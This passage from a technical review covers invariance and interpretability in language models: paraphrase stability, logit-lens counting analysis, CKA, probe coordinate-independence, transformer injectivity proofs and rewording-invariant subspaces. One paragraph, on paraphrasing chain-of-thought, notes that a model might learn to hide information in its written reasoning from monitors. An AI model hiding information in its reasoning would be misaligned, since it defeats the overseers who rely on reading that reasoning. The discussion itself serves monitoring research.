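For someone who uses a language model, the obvious kind of invariance is that the model gives the same answer when they rephrase the question. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defines this with the next-token distribution. Write κ(· | x) for that distribution after the text x. The model is approximately invariant under a group T of logic-preserving transformations if

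TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε for every t in T.

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "French" 0.90, "The" 0.06 and "It" 0.04 after one phrasing of the question about France, and 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 after another. The differences are 0.35, 0.34 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.35. This is a large change, even though "French" is the most probable token both times and an answer that starts with "The" may well continue "official language of France is French". The definition is therefore sensitive to the output's wording, which users mostly don't care about.

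Stability also doesn't imply correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing. Højer's separate condition for valid inference is that if a rule of logic leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x. He argues that training guarantees neither property, because the training objective rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text and has no term for logical consistency. This is a good reason to test for invariance, but it doesn't show that a given model lacks it. Højer's paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any.

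Wasi, Khan and colleagues tested 15 models in *InvariantBench* on 1,200 problems, each in four equivalent forms. The problems covered 16 tasks and 12 types of change. Accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percent for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. The rate of full consistency was below 5 percent for most models, above 48 percent for the best and above 98 percent for humans.

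The two kinds of figure can differ this much because accuracy is an average. A model that gets 80 percent of problems right in every form has no drop in accuracy, yet the share it gets right in all four forms could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, depending on whether its errors fall on the same problems. If full consistency means four right answers, the figure of 5 percent requires at least one error on more than 95 percent of the problems, which means an average error rate of about 24 percent or more per form. The problems must then have been fairly hard for most of the models in any form, unless the criterion was stricter than four right answers.

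A benchmark of this kind can't locate the instability inside the model. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, looked inside several small models that miscount repeated words. Asked to count the number of times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Venkatesh used the logit lens, a method that treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. It multiplies the state by the output matrix, and he then takes the number with the highest score. Layer 26 of 28 turned out to be decisive, and he compared five phrasings of the instruction there:

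| Phrasing | Number read before layer 26 | Number read after layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "how many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| list first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Internal stability and output stability can each occur without the other. The original phrasing and the "how many" phrasing have the same reading before layer 26 but different answers, while "how many" and "tally" have different readings but the same answer.

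The logit lens extracts only one number from a state with thousands of entries, so it can miss differences between the two phrasings. The rest of the state must differ, here or at other token positions, because otherwise layer 26 would compute the same result for both. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to that layer's feedforward network. Its output favours 14 over 10 under both phrasings, slightly more under the original, but the correct number, 10, stays ahead under "how many". When he replaced this output with its average over lists of different words, the answer changed from 14 to 11, which was closer but still wrong.

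Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and then overwrites it. The evidence for the correct representation is weaker than the evidence for the overwriting. For lists of 11 and 12 apples, the logit-lens reading before layer 26 is also 10, so it doesn't track the count there. Linear probes do recover the count at that layer, but Venkatesh trained them on only 13 prompts in which the count rises with the length of the text, so a probe could succeed by using the position of the last token. He also analysed only one prompt per condition, which is enough to show that one kind of stability can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

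### Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so a researcher can replace it with a paraphrase, let the model continue, and compare the new answer with the original. If the answer depends only on the ordinary meaning of the reasoning, a faithful paraphrase shouldn't change it. A change would suggest that the wording carries extra information or that the paraphrase dropped a step. This test matters to people who monitor models by reading their reasoning.

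One reason to expect stability is that models learn from human text, so they should give words roughly their usual meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument in its rule for what counts as readable text. It needs the rule because it aims to measure the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without passing through such text. Under the rule, the model must start from training on material that humans can understand, its output must not gain new symbols or continuous vectors beyond ordinary tokens, and developers must not retrain it to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data.

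This rule doesn't guarantee that the reasoning still works when paraphrased, because a model could satisfy every condition and still come to rely on particular wordings. Developers can apply the rule before training starts, and by design it ignores the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if those effects make the reasoning illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hide information in its reasoning by training on another model's output, and they recommend using their measure alongside direct tests. There is also some evidence that reasoning can help even when its meaning doesn't. Højer cites a 2025 result by Steehly and colleagues in which semantically invalid reasoning still improved performance on certain tasks.

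### Changing the axes instead of the input

Independence of coordinates concerns a change to the axes used to describe a hidden state, while the input stays the same. These axes are partly arbitrary, because one can rotate or stretch a layer's states and adjust the next layer to undo the change without altering the network's outputs. A finding that disappears after such a change depends on the choice of axes.

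A probe with weights (2, −1) gives the state (2, 1) a score of 3. If we measure the first entry in units half as large, the state becomes (4, 1), and the probe needs the weights (1, −1) to give the same score. The first entry seemed to count twice as much as the second, and now they seem to count equally, so this comparison depends on the units even though the score does not. Cosine similarity also depends on the units. It is 0.45 between (2, 1) and (0, 2), but 0.24 between the same two states in the new units, (4, 1) and (0, 2).

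Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which changes of axes a probe should tolerate. They imagine two models that produce identical scores for every token on every input. At the last layer the scores are a matrix Λ times the hidden state, so

Λ* h*(x) = Λ h(x),

where the stars mark the second model. Suppose that both hidden states have the same number of entries, that any change in a hidden state alters at least one score, and that the inputs produce states in every direction. One can then solve the equation, and h*(x) is a fixed invertible matrix times h(x). If the models also add constants to their scores, the relation may include a shift. Models with the same outputs therefore have last-layer states that differ by at most an invertible affine map.

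Lee and Kondor conclude that a family of probes should stay the same family under any such affine map. Linear probes with a constant term pass, because they only need new weights. A family that contains only multiples of the squared first entry fails, because turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the first entry to (u − v)/√2, and the square of that, (u² − 2uv + v²)/2, includes a product of two entries. Lee and Kondor also consider families that have a fixed number of adjustable coefficients and contain every weighted sum of their probes. They prove that the only useful families of this kind that pass consist of all polynomials up to some degree. But the theorem about equal outputs covers only the last layer. Two models could reach the same final scores through quite different intermediate states, so using affine maps as the standard for earlier layers is a reasonable convention that doesn't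 follow from the theorem.

John Wentworth's blog post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory* considers a more radical standard that allows every smooth reversible change of coordinates, including curved ones, and very little stays the same under all of them. If a layer maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers but the result depends only on a summary of 22 numbers, that remains true in any coordinates. Topological facts also stay the same, such as whether the inputs that lead to a given result form one loop or two. For functions on a finite set, the sizes of the groups that share a result don't change. For example, relabelling can't turn a function that sends three of five values to one result and two to another into one that splits them four and one.

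Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, because a suitable choice can make any layer sparse. Many interpretability methods search for sparse features, so their results would carry no information if only coordinate-independent properties counted. Wentworth takes this as a sign that the standard allows too many coordinate systems, and looks for something that would single out better ones, such as the data or the distribution of the initial weights.

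A commenter on the post suggests the network's architecture as another possible source of special axes. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the state by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The original axes may therefore be special just before a ReLU, because rotating them there changes what the network computes unless we also replace the ReLU with a more complicated function.

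### What CKA ignores

Researchers who compare two sets of hidden states must also choose which differences to ignore. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't compare the states entry by entry. In its linear form it works as follows. For n inputs, subtract the average state and compute a table K of the dot products between every two states. Do the same for the other set to get a table L. Then

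CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

CKA is the cosine similarity of two tables of dot products, one for each set of states. It is 1 if the tables are the same up to a common factor. Rotating or reflecting all the states in a set leaves their dot products unchanged, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so these changes don't affect CKA.

CKA doesn't ignore uneven stretching. Suppose four states at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are stretched by a factor of 3 along the first axis. No information is lost, since dividing the first coordinate by 3 undoes the stretch, but CKA between the old and new states is 0.78. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have a CKA below 1 even at the last layer, where, by Lee and Kondor's theorem, an affine map relates their states.

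Because CKA is insensitive to rotation, it can be used to test for equivariance. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) compute CKA between a layer's states for the original images and its states for rotated copies. If the layer is equivariant and ρ(t) is a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of entries, CKA must be 1, so a lower value rules out exact equivariance of this kind. Unlike Lenc and Vedaldi, they don't have to fit ρ. However, a CKA of 1 doesn't establish that the states follow a consistent rule across transformations.

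They checked the approach against mutual information, which measures how well one variable determines another and is unchanged by any reversible relabelling. Computing it is feasible only for small discrete problems, so they used all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. A filter that responds to edges in only one direction scored 0.195 out of 1 for quarter turns but 1 for half turns, where its output only changes sign. A measure based on the assumption that the output turns with the image would have given a large error. When they relabelled a filter's outputs without losing information, mutual information stayed at its maximum while CKA fell towards chance level. In real networks, training on transformed copies of the images usually raised CKA between original and transformed inputs.

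### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, apply Klein's idea to the field as a whole. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test, and they propose four conditions relative to a particular human user:

- *Inference equivariance* requires two routes to agree. Running the model and translating its output into the user's terms must give the same result as translating the input and predicting with the user's own mental model.
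- *Information invariance* makes this checkable. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to test one by one, so the model should first compress the input to a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output.
- *Concept-closure invariance* ensures that the translation is sound. A term must cover the same objects before and after translation, as "black" and "noir" do.
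- *Structural invariance* requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. For a user who thinks only in linear terms, the model must be linear.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) agree with part of this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They accept that symmetries specify what an explanation should ignore, and their framework addresses the related question of which explanations fit the evidence equally well. One of their examples is a network that compresses hidden states and reconstructs them. If the compressed variables are mixed in any reversible way and the mixing is undone before reconstruction, the error is exactly the same. So if one solution has separate variables for speech and music, another can blend the two and fit equally well. A label such as "speech" is justified only if every equally good solution contains that variable.

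One of their two objections is that Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how a violated symmetry makes an existing method fail in a concrete way. This is partly unfair, because Barbiero and colleagues do reject methods that assign importance scores to individual input features, for not reducing the input to a smaller summary. But that argument is about how much work checking takes, and it can't be used to predict when such a method will give a wrong explanation.

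Their more serious objection is that researchers who look only for structure that matches human concepts may miss structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no human counterpart. In a plausible example from Venkatesh's counting study, the mechanism that produces 14 responds to repeated words separated by spaces, and commas switch it off. No user would bring that category to the task. The four conditions are a coherent definition of when a model is understandable to someone, but a poor guide to what a model contains.

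Joshi and colleagues also suggest that the task should determine which changes of coordinates to ignore. Findings used to classify states into two groups only need to remain true under affine maps. Steering a model requires evidence that identifies the relevant subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires evidence that identifies individual variables.

### The same structure in separately trained networks

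A researcher can also leave the inputs unchanged, retrain the network from different random starting weights, and look for what reappears. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers on sequences of four symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the previous one. All three predicted almost as well as possible, but their weights had almost nothing in common.

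For each network he searched for directions along which the 64-entry hidden states both vary and affect the output. He calls the resulting subspace a core if the network still performs the task with only that part of the state and drops to chance without it. Each network had a three-dimensional core. The three cores were nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as for random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space. Yet a linear map could match their contents almost perfectly, with an average correlation near 0.99. He also fitted a matrix to the step from one symbol to the next in each core. The eigenvalues of these matrices, which don't depend on the choice of axes, closely matched those of the process that generated the data.

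Part of this agreement was predictable. Four probabilities that add up to one have three degrees of freedom. Lee and Kondor's argument, applied to the part of the state that affects the output, implies that networks with nearly equal predictions have nearly linearly related states. Schiffman's results are more surprising. In each of six pretrained language models from four families, he found a single direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. In one model, reversing the state along this direction for the text "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Readings along these directions correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

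Schiffman calls such structures invariants, and they are invariant to retraining, but not necessarily to rewording. Six models could all have a direction for grammatical number whose reading shifts with the phrasing. It's also possible for a reading that never changes with the phrasing to exist in only one model.

| Notion | What changes | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | The input | A readout of the hidden state, within ε |
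| Equivariance | The input | The rule ρ(t) that turns the old state into the new one, the same for every input |
| Stable outputs | The input, or the model's own written reasoning | The output distribution or the answer |
| Independence of coordinates | The axes of the representation space | The finding, such as a probe's scores |
| Inference equivariance (Barbiero and colleagues) | The terms of the description, from the model's to the user's | The prediction |
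| Structure shared across training runs | The network | A property computed from each network, such as eigenvalues |

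## Why the whole hidden state is not invariant

The strongest invariance claim is that the whole hidden state stays exactly the same when the input is transformed. For language models, a theorem rules this out for almost any change to the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts have different hidden states at the last token. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones.

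### The theorem and its proof

Let h_θ(s) be the top-layer state at the last token of prompt s, where θ stands for all the network's parameters. The theorem covers every prompt up to a fixed maximum length over a fixed vocabulary. It has three main assumptions:

- Every component is *real-analytic*, meaning that near each point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and softmax qualify, and so do the smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU.
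- The starting parameters come from a random distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform distribution. A set of parameter settings with zero volume then has zero probability.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

The proof begins with a single pair of prompts, s and s′. Sums, products, quotients and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the squared distance between their hidden states is an analytic function of the parameters θ. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. For example, if a toy network with one parameter maps the prompts to the states θ² and θ + 2, the states are equal only at θ = −1 and θ = 2.

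The next step is to show that the distance is not zero for every θ, which requires only one setting of θ that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off the layers so that the last state is just the token's vector plus a position vector, and choose those vectors so that the two states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies information about the token there. A random initial θ therefore separates the pair with probability one. It also separates all pairs with probability one, because there are only finitely many pairs and a finite union of zero-volume sets has zero volume.

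Training could undo this if gradient descent moved many starting points onto the settings where prompts collide. Suppose the loss is θ²/2. Its gradient is θ, so a step of size η moves θ to (1 − η)θ. A step size of 1 would send every starting point to 0, but a step size of 0.5 halves the length of each interval. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, outside a set of zero volume, a gradient step on the real network can stretch or bend a region of parameter settings but can't reduce it to zero volume. The parameters therefore still have a density after every step and avoid the collisions with probability one.

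Researchers often study earlier layers, which *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats separately. At each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same last-token state (a collision) for every θ, or almost no θ produces any collision. Before the first layer, some prompts collide for every θ. Both phrasings of the question about France end in a question mark at the eighth position, so their looked-up vectors there are identical, and only attention makes them different.

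### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, which takes about 5 billion comparisons per layer. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶. They found no collisions, and the smallest distances were far above this threshold:

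| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest value for Llama is a thousand times the threshold. Elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for Llama's final layer at full precision, so the 0.620 is uncertain, but both values are far from zero. The increase with depth is less meaningful than it looks, because Von Strauss found that the states also get longer in deeper layers, and that the distances between the hardest pairs stay roughly constant relative to the average length.

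A random sample contains few nearly identical pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. In Llama and Mistral, the closest pairs they inspected were almost identical code snippets, most differing only in trailing line breaks.

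In another experiment, closer to rewording, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. The next token was "dog" every time, yet no two states in Llama's final layer were closer than 6.2. States that lead to the same prediction therefore don't have to be identical, or even close to each other.

The wording can also be recovered in practice. SipIt, a procedure from the same paper, reconstructs a prompt from the states at all positions in one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, in 28 seconds on average. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an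 efficient method to future work.

### From injectivity to readouts

The consequence for invariance follows in four steps:

1. A rewording is a different sequence of tokens from the original.
2. Different sequences of tokens almost surely have different last-token states.
3. Every rewording therefore changes the state, so the whole state is not invariant with a tolerance of zero.
4. Anything that does stay exactly the same must be a readout that gives the same value for different states.

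The first premise has minor exceptions. For example, if a tokenizer converted all text to lower case, changing the capitalization of the input would not change the token sequence or any hidden state. This invariance would come from the preprocessing, not the network.

The argument applies equally to translations, typing errors and changes of meaning, because injectivity only requires that different texts get different vectors. A function that assigned every text its own random vector would also be injective, but its values would have no useful relation to meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues write that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, and that a failed probe can't be blamed on missing information. That is true in a narrow sense, but a simple probe can still fail because the information is in a form it can't extract.

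### Most projections keep the states apart too

One might expect that a projection onto a subspace, which discards most of the state, would easily remove the differences in wording. But a projection onto a direction u gives two states a and b the same reading only if u · (a − b) = 0, that is, if u is exactly perpendicular to their difference. In the plane, each pair of points rules out just one line of directions. Here are four invented states, for two questions with one rewording each:

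| Text | State | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (0.96, 0.28) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language question | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.24 | language |
| Its rewording | (1, 3) | 1 | 1.80 | language |
| Currency question | (4, 2) | 4 | 4.40 | currency |
| Its rewording | (4, 4) | 4 | 4.96 | currency |

Only four lines of directions give any two of these points the same reading, so a randomly chosen direction gives all four different readings with probability one. One exception is the direction (1, 0), which is exactly invariant because it is perpendicular to both wording differences. Another is the direction of (1, −3), which gives the two originals one reading and the two rewordings another, so the reading depends on the phrasing but not the topic.

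The direction (0.96, 0.28) is tilted slightly from the first. Rewording changes its reading by 0.56, while the two questions differ by 3.16, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.6 but fails with a tolerance of zero. The label in the last column is "currency" if this reading exceeds 3 and "language" otherwise. The label is exactly invariant even though the reading changes, because a discrete readout changes only when the reading crosses a boundary.

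A small change in one state can also break exact alignment. If the last state were (4.1, 4), the two wording differences would be (0, 2) and (0.1, 2), and no direction in the plane would be perpendicular to both. The reading along (1, 0) would change by 0.1 for the second question, though a change that small is harmless in practice.

When a hidden state has thousands of entries, a projection can appear invariant only because the sample of rewordings is small. With 100 questions and 20 rewordings of each, there are 2,000 wording differences. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 2,096 dimensions are perpendicular to all of them, so any network, even an untrained one, has a projection that is exactly invariant on this sample. The projection therefore has to be tested on rewordings that were not used to choose it. With more than 4,096 differences, there is usually no direction perpendicular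 to all of them, and the 28,000 rewordings that Dasgupta and colleagues assembled far exceed that number.

The theorem's method suggests that training doesn't create exact alignment either. The determinant of a square matrix made from 4,096 wording differences is an analytic function of the parameters θ, so if it is non-zero for one setting of θ, it is non-zero for almost every setting. When it is non-zero, no direction is perpendicular to all the differences. A claim that a real-valued linear readout is invariant across a wide range of rewordings therefore needs a positive tolerance.

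### Rounding, training and position

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can merge two states. Von Strauss derives a condition that prevents this. If the rounding step is q, each entry moves by at most q/2, so a state with d entries moves by at most q√d/2. Rounding can therefore bring two states closer by at most q√d, and they remain distinct if the distance between them is greater than that. Llama's states have 4,096 entries, so √d is 64, and a step smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance between states keeps them all distinct.

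Von Strauss found no collisions in unrounded states or in states rounded to 8 bits per entry. When he rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values per entry, 1,713 pairs collided, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding merges states because they are close, whether or not their texts mean the same thing. If the weights are rounded instead, the network changes but can still compute finely graded states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and the smallest distances between states were larger than before the rounding.

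Activation functions that aren't analytic are a smaller problem. In a toy network with states ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ), for example, both states are zero whenever θ is negative, so they collide for half of random initializations. However, all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic activation functions.

The training assumptions are harder to satisfy. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision parameter updates, and developers of large models commonly use both. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that injectivity "is guaranteed" in practical training pipelines. For deployed models, the searches are more direct evidence than the proof.

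The construction with position vectors also doesn't fit models that encode position only in the attention scores. If such a model receives the same token many times, with no special token at the start, every head averages identical value vectors and returns that same vector, whatever the attention weights. The last state is then the same for one copy of the token as for a hundred, for every θ. These collisions involve very unusual text and don't make ordinary rewordings equivalent.

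### Distinct states that are close or treated alike

The theorem guarantees a distance above zero but sets no minimum. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the last-token states of certain pairs of prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. They mainly compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, in models where positional information fades with distance. The states converge because attention computes weighted averages. If a head weights all positions equally, adding a one to a list of nine ones and a zero raises the average by about 0.009, but adding it to a list of 299 ones and a zero raises the average by only about 0.00001.

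In the open model Gemma 7B, the difference between the states approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits, but inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well separated. Without the commas, an extra digit barely changes the state at that length, even though it changes the correct answer to "How many ones are there?" In Nikolaou and colleagues' closest pairs, by contrast, the small difference came from harmless line breaks. So a small distance alone does not show that two texts mean the same thing.

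Very small differences are hard for later layers to use. If two states are 0.001 apart and the outputs should be 1 apart, the remaining layers must magnify the difference a thousandfold. *TIDE* (2026) reports pairs of tokens whose states stay close through most layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model. The states of number tokens are close even at the end. The paper also derives a limit on how well a feedforward network of any width can separate such a pair without making its outputs for other inputs unstable.

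Even a large difference may not change the output, as with the 10,000 prompts ending in "the lazy dog". Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a leading model of the time, for the last digit of a long row of 1s followed by a 0. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. A hint that the digit wasn't necessarily a 1 improved the answers considerably, which suggests that the information was still available but the model hadn't used it. We therefore can't infer from injectivity which differences affect the model's output.

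### The older view that good representations discard nuisances

The theorem conflicts with an influential account of why networks work. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, argued that a good representation keeps what the task requires and discards the rest. They define a *nuisance* n as a variable that affects the input x but is statistically independent of the task y. A representation z is *sufficient* if it contains as much information about y as x does, and *minimal* if it contains as little information about x as a sufficient representation can. It is invariant to n if the mutual information I(z; n) is zero. For a sufficient representation, they prove that

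I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

They also show that some nuisance reaches this bound, apart from a remainder that is usually small. So a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

Suppose there are two topics with four phrasings each, and all eight texts are equally likely. Identifying a text takes 3 bits, 1 for the topic and 2 for the phrasing. If the task is to name the topic, a representation that contains only the topic has I(z; x) = 1, so the bound on information about phrasing is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An injective hidden state identifies the text, so I(z; x) = 3 and the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The state contains both of those bits.

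Achille and Soatto also argued that noise during training and the stacking of layers push networks towards minimal representations, with the last layer the least sensitive to nuisances. An injective network without noise can't follow this pattern, because every layer whose states identify the text still contains all 3 bits. But Achille and Soatto allow representations to be random. Adding noise larger than the distance between two phrasings' states has much the same effect as a tolerance. The phrasings can no longer be told apart reliably, so the states contain less information about phrasing.

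A language model also has a different task, which is to predict the next token of any text. That token often depends on tone, vocabulary and language, so phrasing is mostly not a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, and a state that discarded it would not be sufficient. Their result still applies to a readout for a narrower task. In the example, a correct topic label is sufficient, minimal and invariant, even though the state it comes from also contains the phrasing.

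Training may also reorganise information without removing it. Nikolaou and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each of 100 prompts by adding a different final token, then examined the hidden states in GPT-2 Small. Between the first layer and the eleventh of twelve, the number of dimensions needed to describe the states fell from about 21 to 16, while the smallest distance between them roughly doubled. Nikolaou and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that networks learn by discarding information through compression. The experiment covers one small model, and the growing distances may partly reflect the state vectors getting longer. It also varies only the last token, so it can't show whether the states for two phrasings of the same question move closer together in some directions than in others.

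## Invariance to rewording: subspaces that respond to meaning and ignore phrasing

Almost every rewording changes the whole hidden state, so an invariant has to be a readout that ignores part of it. To find one, Dasgupta and colleagues measure how far a sentence's state moves along each direction when its wording changes and when its meaning changes. They keep the directions in which a change in meaning moves the state a lot relative to a change in wording.

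### A ratio of two movements

The method starts from one sentence, the anchor, such as the question about the official language of France. For each variant of the anchor, the displacement Δz is the variant's last-token state minus the anchor's. The meaning-preserving variants (SP) and the meaning-changing variants (SC) each give a matrix:

S_sp = (1/n) Σ Δz_i Δz_iᵀ, summed over the n meaning-preserving variants,

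S_sc = (1/m) Σ Δz_j Δz_jᵀ, summed over the m meaning-changing variants.

These are covariance matrices, except that they measure variation around the anchor instead of the average. For a direction v of length one, vᵀS_sp v is the average squared distance that rewording moves the state along v, and vᵀS_sc v is the same quantity for changes of meaning. The method looks for directions with a large ratio

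λ(v) = vᵀS_sc v / vᵀS_sp v.

The best direction solves S_sc v = λ S_sp v, a *generalised eigenvalue problem*, and has the largest λ of all the solutions.

Suppose the states have two entries, with S_sc = diag(9, 16) and S_sp = diag(1, 32). Both matrices are diagonal, so we can treat the axes separately. The ratio is 9/1 = 9 along the first axis and 16/32 = 0.5 along the second, so the method picks the first. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance, would pick the second. Changes of meaning move the state further along the second axis than along the first, but rewordings move it further along the second axis than changes of meaning do.

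A real model has thousands of dimensions, but the method uses only ten rewordings of each anchor. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,086 therefore show no movement under these rewordings, and computing the ratio in those dimensions would require dividing by zero. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant r, such as 10⁻⁴, to every diagonal entry of S_sp.

This makes the problem solvable, but it also favours directions along which the ten rewordings happened not to move the state. Add a third axis to the example, with 0.01 in S_sc and 0 in S_sp. Its ratio is 0.01/0.0001 = 100, so the method now ranks it above the first axis, although changes of meaning barely move the state along it. An eleventh rewording might also move the state along this axis, so the directions need testing on held-out rewordings.

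In the last step, the method takes the k directions with the largest ratios (usually k = 32) and replaces them with perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. It then splits each state into its projection onto this subspace, called the *invariant component*, and the remainder, called the *complement*.

### Nine models and 1,400 anchors

Each of the 1,400 groups has twenty meaning-changing variants. Ten are "soft", meaning they keep the topic, as the question about France's currency does. The other ten are "hard" and switch the topic, for example to "What is the longest river in South America?" With the anchors and the rewordings, the data set has 57,400 sentences. Dasgupta and colleagues use half of each group's variants to find the directions and the other half for testing. They study nine models, each from a different family, with 4 to 16 billion parameters.

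Each group consists of rewordings of a single question and has its own subspace at every layer, so the claim of invariance applies only within a group. The subspace for a question about the language of France may not work for one about sourdough bread.

For one group in Llama, the leading ratios generally rise with depth. This may be partly because the states get longer in deeper layers, as von Strauss found. Doubling every state multiplies both matrices by four, which normally leaves their ratio unchanged. But along directions where the ten rewordings produced no variation, the denominator is only the constant r, so if r is the same at every layer, the ratio quadruples. To reduce this bias towards later layers, Dasgupta and colleagues divide each layer's ratios by their sum, and they find the clearest separation in the middle to late layers. For the experiments that replace parts of states,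 however, they chose four layers by the largest undivided ratio, according to their appendix.

Their main geometric measure is the *nuisance energy*. They subtract one group's average state from another's and compute the share of the difference's squared length that lies in the complement of the invariant subspace. This share ranges from 0.011 to 0.023 across the nine models, so about 98 percent of the squared length lies in the invariant subspace. A random subspace of 32 dimensions out of 4,096 would contain about 0.8 percent.

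The measure tests whether the subspace contains the differences between groups, but not whether readings in it stay the same under rewording, which an invariant also requires. The entire space would get a perfect score of zero, because nothing is left in the complement. Averaging over a group's sentences also cancels much of the variation in wording before the measurement begins.

The same limitation affects a test on borderline edits. Changing "I saw the man who was holding a telescope" to "I saw the man with a telescope" makes it unclear who had the telescope. For such edits, the nuisance energy was 0.008 to 0.023, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 for PCA. These numbers don't show whether the model's state moved as it does for a rewording or for a change of meaning.

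### Thirty-two directions from ten sentences

The half of each group used for finding directions has ten meaning-changing variants, so S_sc has rank at most ten, and at most ten solutions can have a ratio above zero. At least 22 of the 32 directions therefore don't respond to these changes of meaning, and the software picks them arbitrarily from thousands of such directions. The appendices don't explain how the number of directions reaches 32.

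Dasgupta and colleagues repeated their interventions with 1, 10 and 32 directions and got nearly the same curves. They conclude that a few leading directions contain most of the structure. This may be right, but 10 and 32 directions should give similar results anyway if the last 22 are arbitrary.

The comparison with PCA is harder to explain. An anchor and its twenty variants are 21 points, and the differences between them span at most twenty dimensions, so PCA with 32 directions keeps all of them. Every direction with a ratio above zero is a combination of these differences and therefore lies inside the PCA subspace. PCA therefore can't leave more of a difference between groups outside its subspace than the ten useful directions do. Yet in every layer after the embedding, the reported share outside is between 0.26 and 0.73 for PCA and at most 0.014 for the contrastive method. The 22 arbitrary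 directions could explain this only by an unlikely coincidence.

Pooling the variants of many groups before the calculation would solve both puzzles, but the paper describes a separate subspace for each group. Until the procedure is clearer, the low nuisance energies are weak evidence.

### Swapping components between sentences

The interventions test whether the later layers use the invariant component. Dasgupta and colleagues take the anchor's last-token state, replace one component with the same component from a donor sentence, and run the remaining layers. They measure the change in the next-token distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more.

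| Component replaced | Donor sentence | KL, nine models | KL, Llama-3-8B |
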